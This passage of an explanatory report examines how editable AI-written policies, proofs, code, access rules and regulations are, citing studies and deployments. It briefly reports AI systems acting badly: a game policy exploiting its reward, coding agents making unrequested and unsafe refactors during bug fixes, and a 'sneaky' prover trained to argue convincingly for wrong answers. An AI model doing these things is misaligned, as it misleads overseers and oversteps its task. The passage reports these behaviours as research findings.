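The agents expected a first result from the recheck by the next morning, and the recheck passed. They estimated that removing enough duplication to load everything into Lean together would take about another week. Lean could trace the final theorem back to its axioms only after that. Two independent tools, Comparator and nanoda, confirmed the finished proof.

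Those checks are only as reliable as the checkers were at the time. If Lean's developers fix another kernel bug, somebody can rerun the same proof on a corrected checker. Using the proof with a newer Mathlib also requires repairing it. At the rate of Lean Pool's last upgrade, the 13 million lines of Fermat code would need about 24,000 lines of changes. This estimate is rough because the code contains so much duplication.

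## Can people revise rules and decision procedures written by AI?

Whether people can revise rules and decision procedures written by AI depends mostly on their form. People can change a short program by editing a line, but they normally have to retrain a neural network. Governments have begun drafting regulations with AI. These look easy to change because they are in ordinary language, but the published accounts cover only the drafting, not how well officials can amend the text later.

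### Why people don't edit neural networks by hand

Engineers often produce a decision policy with reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries actions in a simulator and adjusts the policy to earn more reward. The policy is usually a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions using numbers, called weights, that are set during training.

Consider a warehouse robot that knows its battery level, in whole percent, and whether a parcel is waiting. Its policy could be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action:

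1. If the battery is below 20%, go to the charger.
2. Otherwise, if a parcel is waiting, collect it.
3. Otherwise, wait.

As the batteries age, the manager wants the robot to charge when its battery is below 30% instead of 20%, which takes one edit to the rule. With 101 battery levels and two parcel states, there are 202 situations. The edit changes the robot's action in exactly 20 of them (levels 20 to 29, with or without a parcel), and anyone can see from the text that the other 182 stay the same.

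A small network for the same robot, with one layer of 16 units, has 99 adjustable numbers. None of them is the cutoff of 20, which results from all of them together. An engineer who wants a new cutoff changes the reward or the training examples, trains again and gets 99 new numbers. The new network might start charging at 27% instead of 30%, or start ignoring parcels when the battery is nearly full. The engineer can find out by testing all 202 situations, but a robot with ten sensors and 100 possible readings on each has 10²⁰ situations, so its engineer can test only a sample.

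Nobody can tell from the tree's text that robots that charge earlier may have to queue for the charger. In a bigger tree, the battery question may also appear in several branches, so the manager has to find every copy.

### Turning a network into a program

A method called VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains a network first and then has a tree imitate it:

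1. Run the network in the simulator and record the situations it meets.
2. Record which action the network would choose in each one.
3. Fit a tree to these examples, giving more weight to situations where a bad choice is expensive.
4. Run the tree, add the new situations it meets to the examples, and repeat. Keep the best tree.

The weight in step 3 is the reward the network predicts from a situation minus the reward it predicts after the worst possible action there. For example, predictions of 10 and 9 give a weight of 1, and predictions of 10 and 0 give a weight of 10. In the same year, Verma and colleagues used a trained network to guide a search for policies written as programs.

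VIPER's trees can grow too large for a person to follow. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues limited the size of their trees and converted them to Python. The 64-node programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games. They failed to control two of the simulated walking and hopping robots.

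Kohler and colleagues then edited some of the programs. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives points for killing enemies, so the trained policy left the divers underwater. Adding one line that sends the submarine up when there is a diver raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, the program partly tracked the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two usually move together. They fixed this without retraining by replacing the paddle's position with the ball's.

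The Pong edit is better evidence for readable policies than the Seaquest edit, because it changed a condition inside the program, whereas an engineer could put the Seaquest line in front of a neural network too. In both cases, the researchers were editing programs they had produced themselves. They also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare Pong policies from four methods. They rated the researchers' policies the most understandable, but those ratings don't show whether the practitioners could have made the edits.

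### What a readable policy costs in performance

Recent results suggest that the cost is often small, at least in simulation. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, studied job shop scheduling, which means deciding which job each machine should do next so that all the work finishes as early as possible. Their system, ProRL, searches for a short program that switches between five standard rules of thumb, such as doing the shortest task first. The percentages below show how much longer each schedule took than the best one known:

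| Jobs × machines | Best single rule of thumb | Network that switches between the rules | ProRL's program | Best network that builds schedules directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

In all 16 groups of problems, ProRL's programs beat the network that chose between the same rules. The best of the networks that build schedules directly beat ProRL in 13 groups, by at most about three percentage points. ProRL trained separately on each problem, so these results don't show how well a single program would handle later jobs.

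Hu and colleagues describe the programs as editable, but some edits would be awkward. One program uses the rule "most work remaining" whenever

1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0

where AM is the share of machines that are free and the other letters stand for similar summaries of the workshop. Suppose a foreman wants this rule only when fewer than half the machines are free. The formula has no such cutoff to change. If the other four measures are all 0.5, the program switches at 78% of machines free, but if ST rises to 0.7, it switches at 34%. The foreman could add a separate condition in front, but changing one of the existing numbers would move the switching point in every situation.

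The researchers limited their programs to four levels of conditions because people struggle to understand large programs. In their theoretical analysis, each extra level allows a better policy, so a strict limit may worsen the policy more on harder problems.

Some of the loss in performance can come from converting the policy into a program. One family of methods trains a weighted mixture of many programs and keeps only the most likely one at the end. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) shows a case in which performance fell sharply at that point and further training never restored it. The paper's method penalises the mixture's entropy H, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread across programs, so that the mixture settles on one program during training. The share of the mixture lost at the end is then at most 1 − e^(−H), or less than 10% if H is 0.1. Hu, Zhang and Baier report performance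 comparable to that of neural networks. For the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method found a single if-else statement with five numbers that gets the maximum score.

Language models can now write a policy as code, in place of a trained neural network. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the source code of simulated environments. The policies the agents wrote matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning and needed much less trial and error. *HuGo* (2026) applies a similar idea to humanoid robots. A language model writes the code that sets where the robot stands and reaches, and a separate controller carries out the movements. A person could therefore change where the robot stands and reaches by editing the code, but not necessarily how it moves.

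*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports that the best compromise between interpretability and performance depends on the task, and that more interpretable policies sometimes perform better than less interpretable ones.

### A trial in which people edited their AI teammate

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a cooking game with an AI partner. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. Ten people could edit the partner's decision tree in a graphical editor between rounds. Of the others, some could see the tree but not edit it, some played with the same tree without seeing it, and some had a partner that retrained itself between rounds. The last ten played with a neural network that they could neither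 read nor change.

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored higher than people who could only look at it. Looking at the tree without editing it gave no measurable advantage over not seeing it. In the other kitchen, where players had to pass each other ingredients, editing gave no clear benefit, and the neural network beat every version of the tree.

The network started with an advantage, scoring 295 in the optional kitchen in simulated play before the trial, while the tree scored 171. The trees had only two or three possible outcomes before anyone edited them. People who already knew about decision trees improved more, and ratings of the editor's usability varied widely. With ten people per group, the trial is only modest evidence that ordinary users can improve a policy by editing it directly. The trial measured game scores, so it doesn't show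 how often edits did what people intended.

### Google's scheduling rule

The best-known AI-written policy in daily use is a short formula. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, uses language models to propose programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. Google used it to improve Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. For each machine that could take a job, the rule calculates

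score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use and m is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 80 GB free, so c is still 0.5 but m is 0.1, and the score is −5.8. The job goes to A because A has the higher score. If the job ran on B, 2 processors and 72 GB would be left, and much of that memory might go unused because there would be too few processors to use it.

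According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google preferred it to a policy trained with deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier for engineers to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

An engineer could double the weight on the formula's last two terms in seconds, but finding out whether the change helped would take much longer. The formula doesn't show why all four terms count equally. They do because that version scored well in a simulator of Google's data centres, so the engineer would need the simulator to judge a new version. A bad edit might waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it, because Borg uses the score only to rank machines that it has already found able to run the job.

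Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives two later examples. In two days, the agent found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (fast temporary storage), where earlier work had taken people months. It also improved the rules by which Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data, which cut unnecessary writing by 20%. The announcement doesn't include either set of rules, so outsiders can't judge how readable they are. Neither announcement describes engineers revising a rule after its release.

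Other evolved programs may be less tidy than the Borg formula. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of similar systems. In the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. In the programming-contest tasks, programs stayed about the same size. Adjusting constants was the most common kind of edit, and later editors may not be able to explain the constants that were added.

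### Proofs about access rules

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing access-control rules. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

This logic is simple, but someone editing the rules can still get it wrong. Suppose a company permits managers to view payroll records and forbids contractors to view them. Dana, a contractor, is covering for a manager on leave, so an administrator adds a rule permitting Dana to view payroll. Dana still can't view it, because the "forbid" rule overrides every permit. The administrator has to find the "forbid" rule, possibly among hundreds of others, and edit that instead.

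*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains how a tool can compare two sets of rules. The tool translates each set into a logical formula, and a solver then searches all possible requests and data for a case where one set allows a request and the other doesn't. If the solver establishes that no such case exists, the sets are equivalent. If a new rule listed today's five managers by name instead of permitting all managers, a test on current staff would find no difference, but the solver would find that a sixth manager would lose access.

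This makes refactoring very safe, one of the uses *Cedar* (2024) describes. As with tests and proofs, it helps less when someone wants to change the permissions. The solver can still find a request that the old and new rules treat differently, but an administrator has to decide whether that difference is intended. If contractors can't see payroll because of a promise to a client, an exception for Dana breaks the promise, and a proof about the rules won't show that.

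Like the two delivery-fee programs, equivalent rule sets can differ in how easy they are to edit. For example, if managers can view, correct and export payroll records, giving auditors the same access takes one edit when a single rule covers all three actions, but three edits when each action has its own rule.

Edits to a "forbid" rule need particular care. If a rule causes an error during evaluation, for example by looking up information that a record lacks, Cedar ignores that rule. A faulty edit to a "forbid" rule could therefore let through requests it was meant to block. Cedar has a validator to help people catch such mistakes before they use the rules.

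Cedar's developers also modelled the language in Lean and proved important properties of its design. Those proofs are about Cedar itself, so they don't show that a particular company's rules are sensible. The developers consider Cedar at least as readable as two competing languages, but call that judgement subjective. None of this measures how well administrators can revise rules that an AI wrote.

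### Governments that draft rules with AI

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). A new Regulatory Intelligence Office oversees the work. The planned system would combine legislation, court decisions and public administrative data. The Decoder reports that it would regularly propose amendments. Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws* says the government expects lawmaking to become up to 70% faster.

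A January 2026 white paper from the UAE government describes its AI-assisted lawmaking system as a "digital twin" of all the country's laws. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* explains that the system would look for gaps, conflicts and redundancies, draft legislation for people to review, and track the effects of new laws. The white paper puts coherence and clarity ahead of speed and calls for human oversight.

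The search for conflicts could make law easier to edit, whoever drafted it. When a legislature changes a definition in one law, the meaning of other laws that rely on it may change too, and a drafter can easily miss those changes. But the announcement and the white paper only describe plans, so they don't show whether officials can revise what the AI writes.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". One person who attended a demonstration in December 2025 recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. Another recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. One employee got the impression that the staff's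 job would be to proofread.

### Who could amend the text later?

To judge whether a regulation can be safely reworded, an editor needs to know what the old wording was for. US agencies record much of this in the preamble published with each rule. One staff member remembered the presenter dismissing most of what goes into preambles as "word salad" that Gemini could produce. If officials leave preambles to AI for that reason, a later editor may find a fluent explanation of a clause, even though no official ever considered that reasoning. That would be what Storey calls intent debt, and it would be harder to spot than a missing explanation.

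The editor could also ask the people who worked on the rule. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that legal and policy experts usually do the work that the department wants to hand to AI. If they only proofread a rule, they may learn less about it than if they had written it. This often happened to people when AI wrote their code, but nobody seems to have tested it with regulations. There are also fewer people to ask, because the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, though AI didn't cause those losses.

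Regulations also lack the checks that help people edit other policies. An engineer can try a new version of the Borg rule in a simulator, and an administrator can compare two versions of a Cedar rule set with a solver. But people may discover a mistake in a transport regulation only through a lawsuit or an accident. Correcting it usually means publishing a proposal, inviting comments and giving reasons again, and producing a draft in 20 minutes does little to shorten that process.

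ProPublica reported that the department had already used AI to draft one rule, for the Federal Aviation Administration. The rule was still unpublished in January 2026, so no one had needed to amend it yet.

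## Can AI output be made easier to edit, and at what cost?

AI agents can reorganise finished proofs and programs so that they get higher ratings from reviewers and score better on metrics. This is safest for proofs, because Lean's kernel rejects any rewrite that no longer proves the theorem. Rewritten code sometimes stops working. Researchers have seldom tested whether people find the reorganised versions easier to change.

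### Why training ignores the next editor

Developers commonly train code models by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a standard recipe. In the simplest version, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The two delivery-fee programs would both earn 1.

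One of the methods they study has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts:

signal for an attempt = its reward − average reward of the other attempts

If three of four attempts pass, each of those three gets a signal of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the failure gets 0 − 1 = −1, so the model learns to produce more programs like the three that passed. If all four pass, every signal is 0, so the model learns nothing even if one program is much tidier than the others.

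Developers could add a second reward for readable code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey, recommends reserving such preference rewards for secondary goals and, where possible, granting them only when the code works. But developers would still need a score for editability that a model couldn't raise with tricks like putting the same code on fewer lines.

### Turning one proof into reusable parts

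The other option is to get a correct output first and reorganise it afterwards. Proof-Refactor, the system that Fu and colleagues published in June 2026, does this for Lean proofs in four phases:

1. **Extract.** An agent picks out fragments of the proof, and a tool turns each one into a separate theorem.
2. **Design.** A second AI model proposes more general helper statements to replace similar fragments.
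3. **Prove.** The agent proves the helpers, using the fragments as a guide.
4. **Repair.** The agent rewrites the original proof to use the helpers and deletes the fragments.

The researchers compared it with Claude Code, which refactored the same proofs in a single session with its own refactoring guide. An AI judge then scored both versions. These are the averages for 96 proofs of university competition problems:

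| Quality | Claude Code | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 3.80 | 4.21 |
| Clear, general helper statements | 3.46 | 4.14 |
| Reuse of existing results | 3.84 | 4.24 |
| Readability for people | 3.67 | 4.18 |

On 12 proofs from the 2025 competition, the average score rose from 3.96 to 4.27. The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. When people reviewed 28 of the problems, they agreed with the judge on the better version only 75% of the time. In a smaller test, which the paper describes as a comparison with the original proofs, the system won 39% of the time and lost 52%, although its average score was higher.

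One example shows what a good helper can do. The theorem is that for any sequence K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals is not contained in any Kₙ. (Roughly, a set is compact if it is bounded and no sequence in it closes in on a point outside it.) To prove this, one picks, for each n, a rational number qₙ outside Kₙ but within 1/(n+1) of 0. The set made up of 0 and all the qₙ is compact, but no Kₙ contains it.

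The AI's original 86-line proof showed from first principles that this set is compact. Claude Code moved that argument, almost unchanged, into a helper that works only for rational numbers approaching 0, which left the proof at 84 lines. Proof-Refactor wrote a helper showing that, in any space with a suitable notion of distance, a sequence whose distance from a point x shrinks at this rate converges to x. It then finished the proof with a library theorem, bringing the length down to 52 lines. Someone who later needs the same fact for points in the plane can reuse Proof-Refactor's helper but would have to rewrite Claude Code's.

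Proof-Refactor only adds helpers to a single file. It can't replace bad definitions, which were the main weakness of the agent-written proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem.

### Why a shorter proof can be harder to change

In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) try to make proofs shorter, faster to check and compatible with several versions of Lean, all of which a computer can measure. Their system looks up suitable strategies in a bank of 9,237 for refactoring proofs. It shortened proofs in two collections of competition problems by 88% and 70% on average, and proofs from four research projects by 20% to 34%.

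The researchers also give two proofs of one problem to show that these goals can conflict. Four whole numbers satisfy

ab + a + b = 524, bc + b + c = 146, cd + c + d = 104, abcd = 8!

and the task is to prove that a − d = 10.

| | Long proof | Short proof |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than 130 lines | A few lines |
| Method | Rewrites the equations as (a+1)(b+1) = 525, (b+1)(c+1) = 147 and (c+1)(d+1) = 105, then finds b = 20, a = 24, c = 6 and d = 14 | Shows that b is at most 525, then has Lean try every value |
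| Time to check | Less than a twentieth of the short proof's | More than 20 times the long proof's |

Suppose a refactoring tool replaced the long proof with the short one. If someone then changed 524 to another small number, the short proof might be easier to edit, because Lean could repeat the search. But if the numbers had eight digits, Lean might have to try millions of values. The long proof contains a better idea. Since b + 1 divides both 525 and 147, it must divide 21, so b can only be 0, 2, 6 or 20. Someone adding a fifth number to the problem could see how to extend that argument, which the short proof leaves out.

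When Lean Refactor chose strategies only to shorten proofs, checking time doubled on average in one collection of 194 proofs, mainly because a few became far slower to check. When it prioritized strategies that had previously saved time, checking time fell by 30%. The effect on compatibility with later Lean releases was mixed. In that collection, 166 shortened proofs still compiled ten releases later, compared with 140 originals. In the other collection, of 75 proofs, 43 shortened proofs did, compared with 52 originals.

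The Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition with 60 proofs to refactor, combines the three goals in one score:

S = (L + H + C) / 3

Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, won the track for open models with a score they measured themselves as 82.18. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring*, scored 79.25 with proofs that were 62% shorter than the originals, took Lean 77% less work to check, and compiled on 98% of the required Lean versions.

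Competition entries may not add separate helper theorems, so they cannot use the main step in Proof-Refactor. The winning system also tries deleting named intermediate facts inside a proof and keeps the deletion if the score goes up. A later editor may need those names to follow the argument. Compatibility is the part of the score most clearly useful to maintainers, because Lean updates often break old proofs.

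### Instructions, reviewers and refactoring tools for code

Asking a model for higher-quality code in a single request is the simplest remedy, but in Kadam (2026) it increased the number of problems that code-analysis tools reported and hardly changed the code's complexity. The paper, *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, then reran ten techniques on four models.

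More elaborate techniques often looked good only because they used more computing. Kadam gave each one the same number of model calls as a simple alternative, which generates several versions and keeps the one that scores best on an analysis tool. Planning first, having the model revise its own work and adding a reviewer agent generally did no better than the simple alternative. Feeding the tool's warnings back to the model reduced the warnings further, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for all four models. In a wider comparison, one of 66 techniques for maintainability, speed or security clearly beat the simple alternative, which is about what chance would produce.

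Instructions also did little to stop code from getting worse as agents extended it. Besides their list of bad habits to avoid, Orlanski and colleagues tried telling agents to plan before coding. With either instruction, the code started out tidier, but in most cases its structure then deteriorated about as fast as without it. Planning cut GPT-5.5's average erosion score by 20 percentage points, but also cut the share of steps at which the model passed every test by 6.6 points.

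A dedicated refactoring pass can make deeper changes. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an agent refactor 24,620 small programs twice, once on its own judgement and once with reports from the CodeHealth tool. Alone, the agent mostly renamed things. With the reports, it much more often split long functions into smaller ones:

| | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
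| Passed all tests, without the tool | 62.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Passed all tests, with the tool | 59.8% | 68.6% | 78.7% |
| Passed and improved CodeHealth, without the tool | 17.6% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| Passed and improved CodeHealth, with the tool | 42.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |

The agent could not see the tests, so it could not catch its own mistakes. Many of the refactored programs failed even without the tool. An agent that could run a good test suite would probably do better.

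The guided refactoring also moved some of the complexity instead of removing it. In the Java programs, the number of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825. An editor would find shorter functions but would have to trace more values between them. In the worst code, with a CodeHealth score below about 5 in C++ and 7 in Python, the reports made a successful refactoring less likely. The study measured success with the same metric that guided the agent, and one author works for the company that sells it.

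Agents also refactor when nobody has asked them to. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) reports that their bug fixes frequently include unnecessary or unsafe refactoring, and recommends fixing the bug first and tidying separately, since a change that does both is harder to review. Size limits can also reduce reviewers' work. The Rust project, for example, requires AI-written changes to be small enough to understand fully.

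Having agents make sure every earlier test still passes before they finish a change may be the most promising way to help later changes succeed, and much simpler than refactoring. Pan and colleagues recommend this, though their experiment didn't test it. When they had agents continue from agent-written code that already failed earlier tests, only 1.9% of the tasks ended with all the tests passing. The remedy still has better support than tidying code to suit a metric, since structural metrics didn't explain the later failures that Patel and colleagues recorded.

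### Training models to write answers that others can check

Another approach changes the model instead of its output. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained one model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model, the verifier, could check. The verifier estimates whether each solution is correct. In a "sneaky" role, the prover sometimes writes a solution that argues for a wrong answer, which trains the verifier to reject arguments that only look convincing.

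Training the prover for legibility as well as correctness made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner's model got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss by training two models. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single model trained to do both was right 22.3% of the time, although they note that it might have done better if it could have reasoned before writing its solution. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations clearer.

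Their method resembles proof refactoring, because both settle the result first and then improve how it is written. But a result that is easy to check can still be hard to change. Anyone can confirm in a minute that 24, 20, 6 and 14 satisfy the four equations above, but those numbers alone don't show how to solve the problem when the equations change.

### What the extra work costs

Rewriting a finished output avoids some of the loss in accuracy but takes more computing. The guided agent in Hagatulah and colleagues' experiment used three to five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the unguided one. The two Arena entries each used four graphics processors for about two days, or roughly three processor-hours per proof. At that rate, refactoring the 29,511 theorems in Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take one processor about ten years. A company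 could spread the work over thousands of processors, so computing alone wouldn't rule it out.

Reviewers' time is harder to increase. A proof assistant's kernel can confirm that a refactored proof still proves the same theorem, but a person has to judge whether the new helpers are worth keeping. For code, a person also has to check for changes in behaviour that the tests might miss, which delays the finished feature.

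Making AI output easier to edit saves time overall only if people edit it often enough. Suppose a refactoring takes two hours of people's time and saves 15 minutes on each later edit. It would take eight edits to recover the two hours. The AI-written files that Sawada and colleagues followed averaged three later commits over at least six months. With these made-up times, it would make sense to refactor only the few files that people change often. The time saved per edit matters most here, but most research on refactoring doesn't measure it.

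### Scores that stand in for editability

Researchers usually score the refactored output itself. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has some of the more careful scoring. Each refactoring task has a checklist of about 17 items and an average of 18 tests to check that the code's behaviour hasn't changed. *CodeTaste* (2026) examines whether agents can work out for themselves what needs refactoring. It describes agents that built a web browser quickly until they could no longer extend their own code.

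| Work | What counted as success |
|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | An AI judge's ratings |
| Lean Refactor Arena | Shorter proofs, less checking work and compatibility |
| Hagatulah and colleagues | Passing the tests with a higher CodeHealth score |
| *SWE Atlas* | Passing the tests and the required checklist points |
| Kim and Lee | Keeping the solver's answer and convincing a smaller model when it is right |

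None of these measures involves a person making a later change. They can also miss side effects. Only 70 of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed measured any quality other than their target.

Proofs would be a good place to start testing people directly, because the kernel can check whether an edit succeeded. Researchers could give some mathematicians the 86-line proof about compact sets and others the 52-line version, then ask both groups to prove a similar theorem for points in the plane. The difference in their times would include the time saved, which the break-even calculation needs.

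## Can people control the specification and leave the editing to AI?

People can do this if the specification settles everything they care about and something other than the AI checks the result. Some short programs and many formal proofs come close to meeting both conditions. Large products seem much further from meeting them, because much of what their users rely on is recorded only in the code.

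### The case for giving up direct editing

Justin McCarthy, a co-founder of the software company StrongDM, runs a team in which people must neither write nor review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says the team writes specifications and scenarios (stories about what a user wants to get done). Agents then write the code, run it and keep changing it until it satisfies the scenarios. McCarthy says this became possible in late 2024, when long series of AI edits began to make code increasingly correct instead of accumulating errors.

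People who would leave the editing to AI think that worries about editability date from a time when teams kept old code, with all its shortcuts, because rewriting it took too much work. In *Disposable Implementations*, Treude (2026) calls the alternative *regeneration*, in which agents write a new program from the requirements, tests and other records instead of modifying the old one. Ten copies of a fee table would then matter much less, because the next version need not contain them. Monperrus concludes that reviewers should audit the specification instead of the generated code, since a mistake in the specification carries over into every version built from it.

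Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, cites a precedent in GeneXus, a platform whose users maintained a description of a business's data, rules and reports. A generator turned the description into Cobol or Java, which the users didn't read. Di Santi asks why an AI should write in a human-friendly language if nobody will read the result. In an experiment, a model wrote ten access-control programs in LLVM IR, a form close to machine code. It wrote each one from the same specification without seeing the others, and all ten passed the same tests, including 1,000 random requests. Very few programmers could comfortably edit such code, so a team that chose this form would give up almost all direct editing.

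### How far does the compiler analogy hold?

Supporters often compare language models to compilers. Most programmers don't edit machine code, and they don't feel they have lost control of their programs. *But LLMs are not deterministic!* describes natural language as another large step up in abstraction, like the one from assembly to high-level languages.

Programmers control what a compiled program does because they can edit its source code and the rules of the language fix what each line means. The compiler can vary how the machine does the work, but not what the program does. A plain-English specification is easier to edit than source code, but no rules fix its meaning.

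Regenerating a program from its specification can change behavior that the specification leaves open. For example, the delivery-fee table charges 6 euros for a local parcel of 1–5 kg and 9 euros for one of 5–10 kg, so it doesn't settle the fee for a parcel of exactly 5 kg. A programmer has to choose between `weight <= 5` and `weight < 5`, but someone who hands the table to an agent may never notice the choice. The program might charge 6 euros for a 5 kg parcel until the shop adds a fourth zone and has an agent regenerate it, and then charge 9. If a programmer had added the zone to the source code instead, the fee would still be 6 euros, because the line containing `weight <= 5` would not have changed.

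*Nondeterminism's not the problem* argues that sceptics miss the point with their usual objection that compilers give the same output every time and language models don't. A compiler could choose at random which part of the processor holds each value, and the program would still do what its source specifies. Even if a model answered identically every time, the table still wouldn't settle how to treat the 5 kg parcel. Repeatable answers would help only while the prompt and the model stayed the same, and every edit changes the prompt.

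Source code has gaps too. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) discusses translating a C program in which an addition might overflow, producing a sum too large to store. A translator can't tell from the code whether the original programmer knew this would never happen or relied on how a particular compiler handled it. But C's public standard lists gaps like this, and programmers have had decades to learn about them. In *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, Eline (2026) makes the related point that a production compiler is the work of a software community and not just a piece of code.

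### A specification that leaves nothing open

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, try to make the analogy hold. In their language, the programmer writes only conditions that the result must meet. A language model writes the program, and a verifier called Dafny checks a proof that the program meets the conditions. The model must also prove that the conditions allow exactly one output o for each input x:

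- At least one output satisfies the conditions for x.
- If o₁ and o₂ both satisfy the conditions for x, then o₁ = o₂.

To specify the largest number in a list, for example, the programmer writes that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. For a list containing 3 and 7, only 7 meets both conditions. Without the first condition, 7, 8 and 100 would all be valid results, so Djinnlang would reject the specification. It would also reject the delivery table until someone decided what a 5 kg parcel costs.

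Henniger and colleagues gave two models the same specifications for a Sudoku solver, a compression program and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models wrote and proved all three programs, then had one round to make them faster:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 21 hours | 33 minutes |
| Cost at list prices | $1,026 | $47 |
| Time to solve the hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.13 seconds | 47.8 seconds |

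Both solvers are fully correct because the specification doesn't mention speed. A team that regenerated the program with the other model could get the same answers almost 370 times more slowly. The researchers plan to let programmers specify speed as well.

The specifications were not always shorter than the programs. The one for compression has 81 lines, and GPT-6 Astra's first program for it has 72, plus 206 lines of proof. Treude quotes a practitioner's warning that sufficiently precise specifications "start looking suspiciously like code". People who use Djinnlang would therefore still edit directly, but they would edit a formal specification. That could be an improvement, because the verifier catches contradictions that would otherwise turn up as bugs. But a language model wrote these three specifications too, and although the researchers checked them carefully, they didn't measure how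 easily other people could change them.

Teams also can't specify everything before they start. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) argues that a large system involves many small design decisions, and that people discover part of the design only by building the system.

### What regeneration can lose

Treude imagines a service whose code contains a safeguard for retrying failed transactions, which someone added after an incident but never documented or tested. Suppose that when a payment times out, the program checks with the bank whether the first attempt went through before trying again, but the specification requires only that it "retry failed payments". An agent regenerates the program to support a new currency and leaves out this check, and the new version passes every test. The next time the bank responds slowly, the program charges some customers twice.

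An agent that modified the old code would probably have left the safeguard alone. An agent that regenerates the code can keep only what the records contain. This makes Storey's intent debt more serious, because the behaviour can be lost along with the reason for it.

In trials so far, regenerated code has preserved most of the behaviour that tests check. In *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, Singla and Davis (2026) had agents replace ready-made software packages with new code that did only what each project needed. Across 180 replacements, 64,477 of 64,634 checks (99.8%) still passed, but 14 of the replacements (8%) broke at least one check. The agents could see the checks while they worked, and Singla and Davis warn that a replacement may omit behaviour that nobody tested.

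Better records reduce the risk, but they also need upkeep. In an experiment Treude describes, Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a 239-line module three times from records of its purpose, past decisions and tests. All three versions passed all 37 evaluations, but the records were 805 lines long. In a larger project, agents replaced 86 small services with one program. The old code, including its bugs, served as the specification. The team threw away its first AI-written test suite because the tests checked nothing.

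### A million lines that nobody typed

In the largest published projects without hand-written code, agents kept modifying the same code rather than regenerating it for each change. This preserves old safeguards but lets untidiness build up.

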